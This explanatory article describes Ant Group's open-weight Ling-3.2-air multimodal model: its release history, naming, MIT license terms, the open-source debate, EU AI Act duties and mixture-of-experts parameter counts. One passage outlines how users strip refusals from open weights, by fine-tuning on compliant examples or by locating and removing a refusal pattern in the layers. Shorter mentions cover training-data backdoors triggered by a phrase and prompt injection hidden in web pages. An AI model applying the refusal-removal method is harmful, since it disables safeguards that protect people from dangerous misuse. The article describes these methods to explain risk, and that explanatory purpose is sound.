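# Ling-3.2-air, Ant Group's open-weight model for text, images and video

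## The release of 24 November 2026 and the models before it

Ling-3.2-air is a large language model from Ant Group, the Chinese financial technology company behind the payment service Alipay. It takes text, images and video as input and answers in text. Ant released it on 24 November 2026 by publishing its weights, the learned numbers that make up the model, so anyone with suitable hardware can download and run it independently of Ant. The weights are under the MIT license, a permissive software license, according to TechNode's *Ant releases Ling-3.2-air multimodal model under MIT license* (2026). Ant intended the model mainly for agents, which are models that use tools to complete a task.

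The files are on Hugging Face, a site where developers share models, and on its Chinese counterpart, ModelScope. IT之家's *蚂蚁Ling-3.2-air模型发布并开源* (2026), a notice the Chinese news site IT Home published around noon on the 24th, gives both addresses. Local Model Watch's *「Ling-3.2-air」124BのマルチモーダルMoEモデル* (2026), from a Japanese site that tracks downloadable models, dates the Hugging Face repository to 23 November, Japanese time. Ant probably created the repository a day before it announced the model. The download is about 120 gigabytes, even though Ant stores each number in a compact eight-bit format.

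Running the model requires a serving program, which loads the weights onto graphics processors, accepts requests and computes the answers. Ant supplied instructions for two open-source serving programs, SGLang and vLLM. The SGLang command that Local Model Watch reproduces spreads the model over four processors and calls for a software package named after Ling-3.0-flash-VL, which Ant had released in September. Ling-3.2-air can use that package because it has the same architecture as the September model. The two models differ in the values of their weights, and therefore in how well they work.

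Ant publishes its models under the name inclusionAI, which describes itself on its Hugging Face page as the home of Ant's open-source projects working towards artificial general intelligence, roughly AI that could do any mental work a person can. The company uses the name Ant Ling for its own website and online services for the same models. In Chinese the series is called Bailing (百灵, "lark"). That name also appears in the technical files, where the architecture name of Ling-3.2-air begins with "BailingMoeV3VL".

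### Tokens, parameters, context windows, agents and benchmarks

A language model works on tokens, which may be whole words, fragments of words, punctuation marks or, in a model that accepts pictures, patches of an image. Ling-3.2-air has a vocabulary of 157,184 tokens. To write an answer, it uses all the tokens so far to compute the probability that each token in the vocabulary comes next. It then picks one, adds it to the end and repeats the process, many hundreds of times for a page of text.

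The parameters, or weights, are the numbers used in that calculation. During training, the developer runs large amounts of data through the model and repeatedly adjusts the parameters to improve its predictions. They stay fixed after training, so Ant can release them as files. Ling-3.2-air has 124 billion parameters and uses 5.5 billion of them for any one token. Ant Ling's *Ling-3.0-flash* (2026), a post on an earlier model, explains why Ant quotes both figures: the total describes the model's capacity, while the number used per token largely determines the cost and speed of running it.

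Ling-3.2-air has a context window of 262,144 tokens, which developers usually write as 256K. This is the most the model can take into account at once, including the user's instructions, any documents and images, and its own output so far. It amounts to nearly 200,000 English words, by the common rule of thumb that a token is three-quarters of a word.

The window matters most for agents. A chatbot can answer once and stop. Ant Ling describes an agent as looping through planning, calling a tool, reading the output and retrying failed steps, often for many turns before the user sees a result. A coding agent might search a repository, change several files, run the tests, read the failures and patch the code again. Each round takes time, costs money and adds tokens to the history that the model has to keep in its window, so a saving on one token is repeated thousands of times over a single job.

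In its announcement, Ant emphasized AutomationBench-AA, a benchmark of workflow automation tasks. It reports that Ling-3.2-air completes 61% of them, against 15.7% for Ling-3.0-flash-VL. Benchmark scores depend partly on the test conditions, and a model given less time may get different results. When inclusionAI tested Ling-3.0-flash on Terminal-Bench 2.1, a set of tasks that a model carries out by typing commands into a computer terminal, it allowed two hours per task and averaged three runs. For GDPval v2-AA, a set of professional assignments, it allowed five hours and up to 250 turns.

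### From the first Ling models to Ling-3.2-air

In 2025 Ant's open models came in three main lines: Ling for general use, Ring for reasoning (writing out intermediate steps before answering) and Ming for images, sound and video. inclusionAI's *Model*, a dated list, has its first Ring entry on 1 April 2025, its first Ming entry on 5 May and its Ling entry on 8 May. Ling-lite-1.5, an early Ling model, could handle inputs of up to 128K tokens, half the window of Ling-3.2-air. inclusionAI's *Ling* reports a test in which the model had to find a fact hidden in a text of that length. Ant Ling's *Changelog* begins with Ling-1T, a model in the trillion-parameter class.

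The more recent line starts in April 2026 with Ling-2.6-flash. Ant first put it on OpenRouter, a service that gives developers access to many companies' models, under the anonymous name "Elephant Alpha". It released the weights about two weeks later, as CnTechPost's *Ant Group open-sources Ling-2.6-flash, targeting agent workflows* (2026) recounts. The model has 104 billion parameters, of which 7.4 billion are active. (The index of Ant Ling's *Blog* gives the total as 10.4 billion, evidently a slipped decimal point.)

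Ling-3.0-flash followed on 24 July 2026. At first Ant offered it only through an API, which lets other people's programs send requests to a model running on the provider's machines. Access was free until 3 August, and Ant promised to release the weights after that date. By 21 August it had also released intermediate checkpoints and the base model, the version before Ant trained it to follow instructions and act as an agent. Ling-3.0-flash handles only text. It has 124 billion parameters, the same number as Ling-3.2-air, and 5.1 billion of them are active.

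Ant changed course with Ling-3.0-flash, which is about an eighth the size of its previous flagship, Ring-2.6-1T. inclusionAI reports that the smaller model matches or beats Ring-2.6-1T on key benchmarks. It also took over the role of the Ring line, since it reasons at length by default, though developers can switch the reasoning off for any request. Ant Ling concedes that the small size has drawbacks. Ant gave up some breadth of general knowledge in favour of reasoning and agent work, and the model occasionally mixes Chinese and English in long conversations. Ling-3.2-air descends from this text model, so it is worth testing for both weaknesses. In mid-August Ant added Ling-3.0-tiny, which has 7.9 billion parameters and is small enough to run on a MacBook.

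On 9 September Ant announced Ling-3.0-flash-VL, the first Ling model to accept images and video, and released its weights the same day. Ant built it on Ling-3.0-flash, adding a component that converts images and video into a form the language model can process. It has 5.5 billion active parameters, according to inclusionAI. 杨 (2026), in *蚂蚁百灵系列首个原生多模态模型 Ling-3.0-flash-VL 发布开源*, reports it as the first "native multimodal" model of the series, Ant's term for a model that it trains jointly on text and visual input. Ant's Ming models had already accepted images and video since the previous year. Ant has continued the Ming series, and its later releases include models for speech recognition, speech synthesis and image generation.

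Three weeks later, on 30 September, Ant launched a much bigger model, Ling-3.1-flash. It has 560 billion parameters, about 25 billion of them active, as TechNode's *Ant Group launches Ling-3.1-flash with 560 billion parameters* (2026) reported that day. The weights followed on 15 October, according to 杨 (2026) in *个人智能体爆火！蚂蚁发新模型接招，实测编辑部小助理上线*, a hands-on test for the technology outlet Zhidongxi. Ant intended the model for office work, long software projects and complicated agent tasks, and gave it a context window of a million tokens. Like Ling-3.0-flash, it handles only text. Its download page, inclusionAI's *Ling-3.1-flash*, lists it under text generation and says it builds on the July model.

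Ant launched Ling-3.2-flash on 5 November. It also has 560 billion parameters, with 25 billion active, and a million-token window, and it adds image and video input. Ant promoted it for complex visual understanding, long agent tasks, work with three-dimensional scenes and medical uses. At launch, people could use it only through Ant's chat page and API, free for the first two weeks, as TechNode's *Ant launches Ling-3.2-flash multimodal model with million-token context* (2026) reports.

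The weights of Ling-3.2-flash are now available too. Local Model Watch's *「Ling-3.2-flash」1Mコンテキスト対応のマルチモーダルMoEモデル* (2026) dates their release, also under the MIT license, to 7 December, Japanese time. For the two weeks before that, Ling-3.2-air was the only one of the two that people outside Ant could download.

| Model | Launch (2026) | Weights (2026) | Parameters, total and active | Input |
|---|---|---|---|---|
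| Ling-2.6-flash | April | 29 April | 104B, 7.4B | text |
| Ling-3.0-flash | 24 July | August | 124B, 5.1B | text |
| Ling-3.0-flash-VL | 9 September | 9 September | 124B, 5.5B | text, images, video |
| Ling-3.1-flash | 30 September | 15 October | 560B, 25B | text |
| Ling-3.2-flash | 5 November | 7 December | 560B, 25B | text, images, video |
| Ling-3.2-air | 24 November | 24 November | 124B, 5.5B | text, images, video |

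### What "flash" and "air" mean

Despite its name, Ling-3.2-air is not a slimmed-down version of Ling-3.2-flash, which came out nineteen days earlier. The change from "flash" in the September model's name to "air" does not indicate a smaller size either.

The names are confusing because "flash" changed its meaning in the autumn. In version 2.6 it referred to a model of about 100 billion parameters, the small companion to a trillion-parameter flagship, and in version 3.0 to one of 124 billion. With version 3.1 Ant moved the name to the 560-billion size, four and a half times as large, so the 124-billion size needed another name. "Air" first appears on LingSante-3.1-air-VL, which Ant's healthcare team made for medical work. inclusionAI's *LingSante-3.1-air-VL* gives the model's size as 124 billion parameters and its starting point as Ling-3.0-flash-VL. Ling-3.2-air applies the same label to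 a general-purpose model. The 3.2 names also drop the suffix "VL", for vision and language, although both 3.2 models accept images.

Ling-3.2-air is therefore the successor to Ling-3.0-flash-VL, and is the same size. Ant measures its progress against that September model, and IT之家 describes the new model as continuing the same architecture.

The dimensions of the networks support this. A language model processes each token through a stack of layers, and between layers it represents the token as a list of numbers of fixed length. Ling-3.2-air has 42 layers and lists of 2,560 numbers. Ling-3.0-flash, the text model underneath Ling-3.0-flash-VL, has the same figures and matches Ling-3.2-air on every other dimension that Ant gives for both. Ling-3.2-flash has 72 layers and lists of 4,096 numbers, and each layer has 64 attention heads, the units that draw on earlier tokens, compared with 32 in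 Ling-3.2-air. Ant would have had little reason to trim Ling-3.2-flash to exactly the shape of an older, smaller network that it already had.

Ling-3.2-air may still have learned from Ling-3.2-flash, even though its shape matches that of the September model. Developers often train a small model partly on answers written by a larger one, a technique called distillation. This does not affect the model's dimensions, so Ant could have trained Ling-3.2-air on answers from Ling-3.2-flash while using the September model's design with new weights.

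## What open weights and the MIT license allow

Anyone who downloads Ling-3.2-air gets the weights but not the training data, which would show whether the model learned from Ling-3.2-flash. This is usual for open-weight models, whose developers may keep the data and training code private. The license determines what people may do with the files, and Ant chose a very permissive one, the MIT license.

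### The MIT license, clause by clause

The MIT license is about 170 words long and consists of a permission, a condition and a disclaimer. It dates from the 1980s, when the Massachusetts Institute of Technology wanted to share software with few restrictions.

Ant permits "any person obtaining a copy" to use, copy, modify, merge, publish, distribute, sublicense and sell the model. Using a language model means running it, which anyone may do for any purpose and on any scale without asking or paying Ant. Modifying it usually means fine-tuning, which is further training on a smaller set of examples to improve the model at a particular job or make it answer in a particular way. It can also mean storing each weight less precisely to save memory. The license also lets anyone convert the model to another file format and post the result online. On release day, Local Model Watch already listed a version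 in GGUF, a format popular for running models on personal computers.

A company may also sublicense its version, passing it on under its own terms. For example, it could forbid customers from copying a fine-tuned Ling-3.2-air, but they could still download the original from Ant and use it under the MIT license.

The MIT license's only condition is that every copy of the model, or of any "substantial portion" of it, must include Ant's copyright notice and the text of the license. This applies only to people who distribute copies, so a company that runs the model on its own servers and sells the answers does not have to mention Ant. People who modify the model do not have to publish their changes. A "copyleft" license such as the GPL, by contrast, requires anyone who distributes a modified program to share its source code. It is unclear how much of a model counts as a substantial portion. Copying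 one of the 42 layers into another network might count. Training a new model on Ling-3.2-air's answers probably would not, because the new model would contain none of the original weights.

Under the license's disclaimer, Ant supplies the model "as is", accepts no liability for what it does, and does not promise that the files infringe nobody's rights. The lack of that promise matters more for a model than for most software because models can memorize passages of their training text, and courts have disagreed about the legal consequences. In November 2025 a Munich court held that OpenAI's models contained copies of song lyrics they had memorized. A week earlier a London court had held that the weights of an image generator were not an infringing copy of the pictures used to train it. If a rights holder brought such a claim over Ling-3.2-air, a company distributing the model could not rely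 on the license to make Ant pay.

Model weights may not need a copyright license. Copyright generally protects human authorship, and an automated process sets the 124 billion numbers in Ling-3.2-air. If a court decided that nobody owned copyright in them, people could copy them without Ant's permission, and Ant could not use copyright to enforce the license's notice condition. Little would change for most users, since the license already lets them do what they want.

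### Other licenses, and access through an API

Apache 2.0, the other common permissive license for models, differs from the MIT license mainly on patents. Each contributor to an Apache-licensed work expressly licenses any of its patents that its contribution would otherwise infringe. A user who files a lawsuit claiming that the work infringes a patent loses that patent license. The MIT license does not mention patents. Many lawyers think its permission to use and sell the work implies a license to the licensor's own patents, since it would be odd to invite people to use something and then sue them for using it. A cautious company would still prefer an explicit patent license. Neither license protects users against patents held by third parties.

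Apache 2.0 also requires people to mark the files they have changed. The MIT license has no such requirement, so a buyer may have no way of knowing how much a copy of the model differs from the original unless the seller tells them.

Some other developers publish weights but restrict their use. A noncommercial license, for example, lets a researcher test a model but doesn't let a company build a paid product on it. Meta's license for its Llama models allows commercial use, but companies that had more than 700 million monthly users when the model came out must ask Meta for separate permission, and the license prohibits certain uses for everyone. The MIT license has neither restriction. People can download all of these models, so a business cannot know from the term "open weights" alone whether it may use one.

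Someone who uses a model through an API has no copy of it. The provider sees the requests, sets the price, and can replace the model with a newer one or close the account. For example, in September 2026 the model catalogue LLM Reference listed Ling-3.0-flash-Sante, a medical version of Ant's July text model, as proprietary, with free access through online services but no released weights. A hospital trying it then would have had to send its text to someone else's server. Ant has since released the weights under the MIT license, so the hospital could now run the model on its own machines and keep patient records in the building.

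Self-hosting Ling-3.2-air requires several data-center graphics processors, so many users will still rent access. Because any hosting company may offer the model, these users can switch hosts without changing models.

### Is Ling-3.2-air open source?

The Open Source Initiative (OSI), a nonprofit that has maintained the standard definition of open-source software since 1998, has approved the MIT license. In October 2024 it published a separate definition for AI, which requires that people be free to use a system for any purpose, study how it works, modify it and share it. The developer must therefore release the weights, the complete code for training and running the system, and a description of the training data detailed enough for a skilled person to build a substantially equivalent system. The description must cover where the data came from, how the developer selected, labelled and filtered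 it, and which data others can obtain and where.

| Component | Published for Ling-3.2-air | Required by the OSI |
|---|---|---|
| Weights under an open license | yes | yes |
| Software and settings for running the model | yes | yes |
| Code for training and for filtering data | no | yes |
| Data description detailed enough to rebuild from | no | yes |
| The training data themselves | no | no |
| Technical report | no | no |
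| Benchmark scores | yes | no |

Ling-3.2-air therefore doesn't meet the OSI's definition, though not because of its license. Microsoft's Phi-2, which also has an MIT license, failed when the OSI tested the definition on existing models. OLMo, from the Allen Institute for AI, passed because its developers had published their data and training code as well as the weights.

A technical report would help outsiders understand how Ant trained the model, though it would not be enough to pass. Ant has provided papers before. The download page for inclusionAI's *Ling-2.6-1T-base*, a trillion-parameter model from the previous generation, links to a research paper from June 2026.

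Ant and the press call these models open source anyway. IT之家 announced that Ling-3.2-air was released and "开源", the usual Chinese word for open source. TechNode's *Ant Group open-sources 560-billion-parameter Ling-3.1-flash AI model* (2026) uses the term in its headline but describes a release of weights. Ant's usage varies. Ant calls LingSante-3.1-air-VL, the medical model mentioned earlier, open source on its download page, but inclusionAI's *LingSante-3.1-flash* introduces a larger medical model as "open-weight".

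Defenders of the broad usage point out that weights are what users change. Retraining a model of this size from scratch would cost millions of dollars, and hardly anyone would do it even with the data. Fine-tuning needs only the weights and some new examples. Developers also have legal reasons to hold data back. They may have the right to train on a text but not to republish it, and a large web crawl contains personal information. Defenders also argue that a definition few useful models can meet gives developers little reason to be more open.

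Critics compare weights to a compiled program, which a computer can run but a person can hardly read. Nobody calls a compiled program open source just because people can patch it. "Source" has traditionally meant the form that the program's own developers work on. Ant improves its models by changing the data and the training procedure as well as adjusting finished weights, so on this argument outsiders lack materials that Ant has. Some critics think even the OSI is too lenient, because it accepts a description of the data in place of the data.

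Without the training data, outsiders can only partly check Ant's claims. Anyone with the hardware can rerun a test such as AutomationBench-AA, which is an advantage over a closed model. But a model does better on tasks that resemble its training examples, and only the data would show how close the resemblance is. Outsiders would also need the data to check properly for a hidden backdoor, a behaviour that someone plants through the training data and that appears only when a particular phrase turns up. Testing can miss it if nobody tries the phrase.

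The critics have the better argument about calling Ling-3.2-air "open source", since users cannot study how it came to behave as it does. "Open weights under an MIT license" is longer but describes exactly what Ant has released. The defenders are right that these rights are valuable, as three practical cases show.

### Selling a copy, removing refusals and withdrawing the model

The license allows a firm to fine-tune Ling-3.2-air on insurance claims and sell the result to insurers without paying Ant or showing it the changes. If the firm delivers the weights, it has to include Ant's copyright and license notice. It may not imply that Ant endorses the product, because the MIT license grants no rights in Ant's name or trademarks. The license's disclaimer protects Ant, but the firm is still responsible for what it promises its own customers. Under a directive that EU countries have to apply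 from 9 December 2026, software counts as a product, and a seller cannot use a contract to exclude liability for injuries that a defective product causes.

A user may also want a version that never refuses a request. Developers train most chat models to refuse some requests, such as those for help making a weapon. A user with the weights can undo much of this training by fine-tuning the model on examples in which it complies. In another method, which needs no further training, the user runs harmful and harmless requests through the model, compares the numbers that its layers compute for each, and finds a pattern associated with refusing. Removing that pattern from the weights makes many models stop refusing and changes little else.

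The MIT license allows users to apply both methods and post the result. Laws against fraud, malware or weapons-making still apply to what people do with the altered model. A license with a list of forbidden uses would give Ant grounds to sue, but it would not stop a user from changing a file on a private computer. An API provider can notice abuse and cut off the account. Ant cannot do this for copies it does not run. If it discovers a dangerous weakness in Ling-3.2-air, it can publish a corrected version but cannot make people switch to it.

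For the same reason, Ant could not really withdraw the model. It could delete its pages on Hugging Face and ModelScope and put a stricter license on the next version. But people who already had copies could keep using and sharing them, and the recipients would have the same permission, because the license covers anyone who obtains a copy. The license has no clause for ending it, and a court would probably be reluctant to let Ant revoke it against businesses that had relied on it. However, the MIT license is not expressly irrevocable, unlike Apache 2.0, and in some legal systems the giver of a free permission can take it back. A company that depends on Ling-3.2-air would be wise to store its own copy of the weights with the license file, as proof of the terms on which it received them.

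Anyone who stores the weights should also store the serving software, because the SGLang package that runs the model is a development version and the license doesn't require anyone to keep it available.

### A medical derivative and its warnings

Ant made LingSante-3.1-air-VL, a derivative model, by modifying Ling-3.0-flash-VL, the predecessor of Ling-3.2-air. Ant needed no permission because it owns Ling-3.0-flash-VL, but the MIT license would have let an outside company modify it too.

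inclusionAI describes four uses on the model's page: writing reports on medical images, assessing health from pictures and documents, searching and summarizing medical evidence, and operating medical software through its screens. The health assessments include recognizing skin diseases, analyzing meals and interpreting test reports. Ant lists text and images as inputs, but not video, which the parent model also accepts. The model cannot search or operate software by itself. inclusionAI says the user has to supply an environment that provides the tools, tracks what has happened so far and checks the model's actions. Ling-3.2-air also needs such an environment, because weights alone can only produce text.

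Ant attaches warnings to its medical models. It calls LingSante-3.1-air-VL a research model and "not a medical device". inclusionAI's *Ling-3.0-flash-Sante* warns that the medical text model's output may be incomplete or wrong and must not replace professional advice, diagnosis or treatment. For high-stakes uses, Ant requires review by a qualified person, independent checking of the output, and compliance with privacy, security and healthcare rules.

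These requirements are not part of the MIT license, so a clinic that ignored them would keep its right to use the model. It could still be liable under medical law, and the warnings would help Ant argue that it had never offered the model for diagnosis. In the EU, software becomes a medical device when its manufacturer intends it for a medical purpose such as diagnosis. A company that sold LingSante-3.1-air-VL as a tool for diagnosing skin cancer would probably count as the manufacturer of a medical device and have to do the required testing, even though Ant says that the model is not a medical device.

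For Ling-3.2-air, Ant seems to have published much less about safety. Local Model Watch's long summary of the model card, the document that accompanies the weights, covers the architecture, benchmark scores and how to run the model. The only weakness it highlights is in legal work, where few of the model's answers pass when they are also checked for invented facts. The summary mentions no tests of whether the model refuses dangerous requests, how easily a user can talk it out of refusing, or how it behaves when given tools. Ant's documentation for Ling-3.0-flash-VL similarly includes scores and setup instructions but no account of safety testing. Ant may have run such tests without publishing them.

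This information is arguably more important for a general model than for a medical one. Ant recommends Ling-3.2-air for work in browsers, office software and terminals, where a mistake can delete a file or send an email. An agent that reads web pages can also come across instructions that an attacker has hidden there, a trick known as prompt injection. A company considering giving the model access to its systems would have to measure these risks itself, but with the weights it can at least do so privately and as thoroughly as it likes.

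### Duties under the EU AI Act

The European Union's AI Act puts duties on companies that supply general-purpose AI models, which can do a wide range of tasks and be built into other companies' products. The duties have applied to new models since 2 August 2025. Since 2 August 2026, the European Commission has been able to fine companies that breach them up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The Act also covers companies outside the EU that place a model on the EU market, which includes offering it for download. The MIT license excludes no country, so Ant probably has to comply.

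A provider of a general-purpose model normally has four duties under Article 53. It must:

- keep technical documentation for the authorities
- give information to companies that build on the model
- have a policy for complying with EU copyright law, including respect for owners who have opted out of text and data mining
- publish a summary of the content used for training

Providers outside the EU must also appoint a representative there. Providers of open-source models are exempt from this requirement, the documentation duty and the duty to inform other companies, but they must still have a copyright policy and publish the summary. *What Open-Source Developers Need to Know about the EU AI Act's Rules*, a guide from Hugging Face, explains these exemptions and refers developers to the Commission's guidelines, code of practice and template for the summary.

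The Act's test of openness is easier to pass than the OSI's. The license must allow people to access, use, modify and distribute the model, and the provider must publish the weights and information about the architecture and usage. The provider does not have to release the training data or training code to qualify. Ling-3.2-air appears to pass this test, so it can be open source under EU law while failing the OSI's definition. This gives companies a practical reason to prefer the broader sense of "open source". The Commission's guidelines add that the provider must not charge for the model, but it can sell optional services alongside a free download without necessarily losing the exemption.

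Publishing a summary of training content is the duty most visible to the public. The European Commission's *Explanatory Notice and Template for the Public Summary of Training Content* (2025) sets out the required form, which providers must complete before they place a model on the EU market. They identify themselves and the model, and give the types of data and the overall size of the training set. They describe the sources by category: public datasets, data licensed from others, pages crawled from the web, data from users, and synthetic data, which other models generated. They name the most heavily used domains for crawled pages, and explain how they respected copyright opt-outs and removed illegal content.

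A summary of this kind lets a newspaper see whether a developer drew heavily on its site. It does not list individual works, and nobody could rebuild the dataset from it, so it would not satisfy the OSI. Ant appears to know of the requirement, since inclusionAI's download page for Ling-3.1-flash has a section headed "Training Content Summary". Local Model Watch mentions no summary for Ling-3.2-air. If Ant has not published one elsewhere, it has probably failed to meet the requirement, which does not exempt open models.

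A firm that fine-tunes Ling-3.2-air rarely takes on these duties. Under the Commission's guidelines, it becomes the provider of a new model if its modification uses more than a third of the computation that went into training the original. If the firm cannot find out or estimate that figure, the threshold is a third of 10<sup>23</sup> operations. Reaching this fallback threshold with Ling-3.2-air would take fine-tuning on about a trillion tokens, far more than a firm would normally use. A firm that exceeded the threshold would have to document only its own modification.

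### The threshold for systemic risk

The Act puts heavier duties on providers of models with "systemic risk", those capable enough to cause large-scale harm. These providers must test their models for dangerous abilities, reduce the risks, report serious incidents and protect the models against theft. Open-source models in this class lose their exemptions. The Act presumes that a model belongs to the class if its training took more than 10<sup>25</sup> arithmetic operations.

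Ant has not given the figure for Ling-3.2-air, but a standard approximation shows roughly where it must lie. To process a token, a model performs about two operations for each parameter it uses, a multiplication and an addition. In training, the computer must then work out how to adjust each parameter, which takes about four more. With 5.5 billion active parameters, the cost per token is

6 × 5.5 billion = 33 billion operations.

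At 33 billion operations per token, training would reach the threshold of 10<sup>25</sup> operations after about 300 trillion tokens. Developers have typically trained recent models of this size on about 10 to 40 trillion tokens. At 40 trillion, training Ling-3.2-air would have taken about 1.3 × 10<sup>24</sup> operations, roughly an eighth of the threshold.

The approximation leaves out some of the work, such as comparing tokens with one another and processing images, but including it would change the result only if it made the total several times larger. The Commission also counts computation that a developer uses to generate synthetic training data. If Ling-3.2-flash generated some of the training text, each token took about 50 billion operations, two for each of the model's 25 billion active parameters. It would have had to generate about 200 trillion tokens to reach the threshold from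 synthetic data alone.

Training Ling-3.2-air therefore almost certainly took fewer than 10<sup>25</sup> operations. It very probably took more than 10<sup>23</sup>, the threshold in the Commission's guidelines for treating a model that generates text as general-purpose, because training on about 3 trillion tokens would be enough to reach it. The 560-billion-parameter models are closer to the upper limit and, with 25 billion active parameters, would cross it if trained on about 67 trillion tokens.

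The Commission can still designate a model below the threshold as a systemic risk, on grounds such as its abilities or its number of users. Training computation is an increasingly rough guide to either. For example, the two Ling models with 124 billion parameters have the same number of active parameters, so they require the same computation per training token, but the newer one completes about four times as many of the AutomationBench-AA tasks.

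## Total and active parameters in a mixture of experts

Ling-3.2-air has 124 billion parameters but uses only 5.5 billion of them for each token. It is a mixture of experts, meaning that most of its layers hold hundreds of small networks and send each token to only a few of them. The model therefore needs little computation for its size, but running it still requires enough memory for all 124 billion parameters.

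### From a dense layer to 512 experts

In each layer of a language model, attention first adds information from earlier tokens to each token's list of numbers. A feed-forward network then processes each list separately. In a large model, these networks hold most of the parameters.

In a dense layer, every token passes through one large feed-forward network and uses all its parameters. Ant's models use a form called SwiGLU, according to *Every Activation Boosted* (2025), the technical report on the Ling 2.0 series. It has three matrices (rectangular grids of parameters). The first two each convert the token's list of numbers into a new list. The network passes one of the new lists through a curve that flattens most negative values to nearly zero, then multiplies the two lists number by number, so that one controls how much of the other gets through. The third matrix converts the product back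 to the original length. Ling-3.2-air has dense networks only in its first two layers, where each token's list goes from 2,560 numbers to 6,144 and back.

The other 40 layers each have 512 experts, which are networks of the same form but much narrower, going from 2,560 numbers to 768 and back. A small component called the router gives each expert a score between 0 and 1 for the current token. The eight experts with the highest scores process the token. So does one more, the shared expert, which processes every token and can learn whatever is useful to all of them. The layer then adds up the nine results:

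y = E<sub>shared</sub>(x) + c × (g<sub>1</sub>E<sub>1</sub>(x) + … + g<sub>8</sub>E<sub>8</sub>(x))

Here x is the token's list of numbers, E<sub>1</sub> to E<sub>8</sub> are the chosen experts, and each weight g is an expert's score divided by the sum of the eight scores. If an expert scores 0.8 and the eight scores add up to 4, its weight is 0.2. The constant c keeps the router's output at a steady size during training. Ant set it to 2.5 in Ling 2.0, whose router closely follows that of DeepSeek-V3, an earlier open-weight model. Ant's specification for Ling-3.2-air gives the number and size of the experts but not these details of the router, which may have changed since Ling 2.0.

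The experts and the router learn together, and despite the name "expert", nobody assigns each one a subject such as law or chemistry. Researchers who have looked inside such models have often found that the experts divide by kind of word or punctuation instead. The router also selects experts separately in every layer. With 512 experts there are about 10<sup>17</sup> possible sets of eight, so even a single layer can process tokens in many different ways.

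### Load balancing

Without intervention, a router tends to send most tokens to a few experts. An expert that happens to receive more tokens early in training improves faster, so the router scores it higher and sends it still more, while experts that receive few tokens learn almost nothing. An uneven load also wastes hardware, because developers spread the experts over many processors, and all of them have to wait for the one with the busiest experts.

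An older remedy adds a penalty for uneven loads to the quantity that training tries to minimize. This works, but it pulls the parameters away from what would predict the next token best. For Ling 2.0, Ant instead gave each expert a bias, a number that the router adds to the expert's score when it picks the top eight. The bias affects only the choice. The weights in the formula still come from the original scores. After each training step, Ant updated the biases by this rule:

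b<sub>i</sub> ← b<sub>i</sub> + u × (sign(e<sub>i</sub>) − mean of sign(e) over all experts)

The sign of the error, sign(e<sub>i</sub>), is +1 if expert i received fewer tokens than average and −1 if it received more. Suppose 312 experts are underused and 200 are overused. The mean of the signs is then about 0.22, so each underused expert's bias rises by 0.78u and each overused expert's falls by 1.22u. Subtracting the mean makes the changes sum to zero, which stops the biases from drifting up or down together. Ant used a step size u of 0.001 for most of training and 0.0001 towards the end.

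Some systems cap the number of tokens an expert may process and let the rest skip it. *Every Activation Boosted* says that Ling 2.0 has no such cap because skipping would harm the model's performance. The paper also says that the first layers are dense because this improves the balance between experts and reduces the number of parameters without making the model worse. The two smaller Ling 2.0 models have one dense layer each, and the largest has four.

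### Counting to 124 billion and 5.5 billion

The dimensions that Local Model Watch lists for Ling-3.2-air are enough to reconstruct most of both parameter counts. An expert has three matrices, each connecting 2,560 numbers with 768:

3 × 2,560 × 768 ≈ 5.9 million parameters.

The 512 experts in each of 40 layers therefore hold 120.8 billion parameters, about 97% of the model. A token uses nine experts per layer, including the shared one, or about 2.1 billion parameters. The rest of the model is small, but a token uses nearly all of it:

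| Part | Stored (billions) | Used per token (billions) |
|---|---|---|
| 512 chosen-from experts, 40 layers | 120.80 | 1.89 |
| Shared experts, 40 layers | 0.24 | 0.24 |
| Dense networks, 2 layers | 0.09 | 0.09 |
| Routers | 0.05 | 0.05 |
| Input table | 0.40 | almost 0 |
| Output table | 0.40 | 0.40 |
| Attention, 42 layers | about 2.4 | about 2.4 |
| Vision encoder | about 0.4 | about 0.4 |
| Total | about 124.8 | about 5.5 |

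The input table holds a list of 2,560 numbers for each of the 157,184 tokens in the vocabulary, and the model looks up one list at a time. The output table is the same size, but the model uses all of it to compute the probability of every possible next token. The count assumes the two tables are separate.

The last two parts are estimates. Ling-3.0-flash-VL has 0.4 billion more active parameters than the text-only Ling-3.0-flash, probably because of the component that processes images. The figure for attention is the text model's 5.1 billion active parameters minus everything else, so the right-hand column had to add up to about 5.5 billion. A separate estimate gives a similar figure for attention, 2.2 billion parameters, assuming that each of the 32 attention heads works with 128 numbers, as in Ling 2.0, and that each layer has five matrices of the corresponding size.

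Ant's total also confirms that each expert has three matrices. With only two, the experts would hold about 80 billion parameters, and nothing else in the model is large enough to make up the difference. The same method gives about 103 billion parameters for the earlier Ling-flash-2.0, which has 256 larger experts in all but one of its 32 layers, matching Ant's figure.

### Why the download has 127.9 billion

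Local Model Watch counted 127.9 billion parameters in the files of Ling-3.2-air, about 3 billion more than the table's total of 124.8 billion. An extra layer for multi-token prediction would account for almost exactly this difference. The main model predicts the next token, and such a layer learns to predict the one after that. If it has a full set of 513 experts like the other layers, it holds 3.0 billion parameters in experts and nearly 0.1 billion in attention and other parts, or about 3.1 billion in total.

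Each of Ant's earlier Ling 2.0 models has one such layer, and Ant found that training with it consistently improved results in code and mathematics. The extra prediction counted for a tenth as much as the main one in training. The command for running Ling-3.2-air turns on NEXTN, an option that uses a layer like this. Ant's command for Ling-3.0-flash-VL lacks the option, and that model's files contain only about 125 billion parameters, so Ant probably left the layer out of the September download.

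People usually leave this layer out of a model's quoted size because the model can generate text without it, but loading the layer still takes memory.

### Why all the experts need memory

A processor computes only with the experts that the router picks, but the router picks them only when a token reaches the layer, and the next token will probably need different ones. If the router spread tokens evenly and at random, 64 tokens would use about 63% of the experts in a layer, and 300 tokens would use 99%. Real text is less random and may take more tokens to use them all, but a single page is enough to use most of the model. Fetching experts from a disk each time would be far too slow, so the serving program keeps all of them in memory.

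Sparsity reduces the amount of data read from memory. When a model generates text for one user, reading parameters from memory usually takes longer than calculating with them. A dense model of 124 billion parameters would have to read all of them for every token, over 20 times as many as Ling-3.2-air reads. This advantage shrinks when a server handles many users at once, because their tokens use different experts and the server reads most of the model at each step. It can then use each read for many tokens, as it could with a dense model, so the main saving is in arithmetic.

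### Eight-bit weights and the size of the file

The memory needed for the parameters depends on the number format. Developers have usually trained and released models in BF16, which uses 16 bits, or two bytes, per parameter. Ant distributes Ling-3.2-air in FP8, which uses eight bits. In the usual version of FP8, one bit gives the sign, four give the rough size of the number and three give its digits. Rounding to this format can change a parameter by up to about 6%. But each result in the network is a sum over hundreds or thousands of parameters, so many of the rounding errors cancel out.

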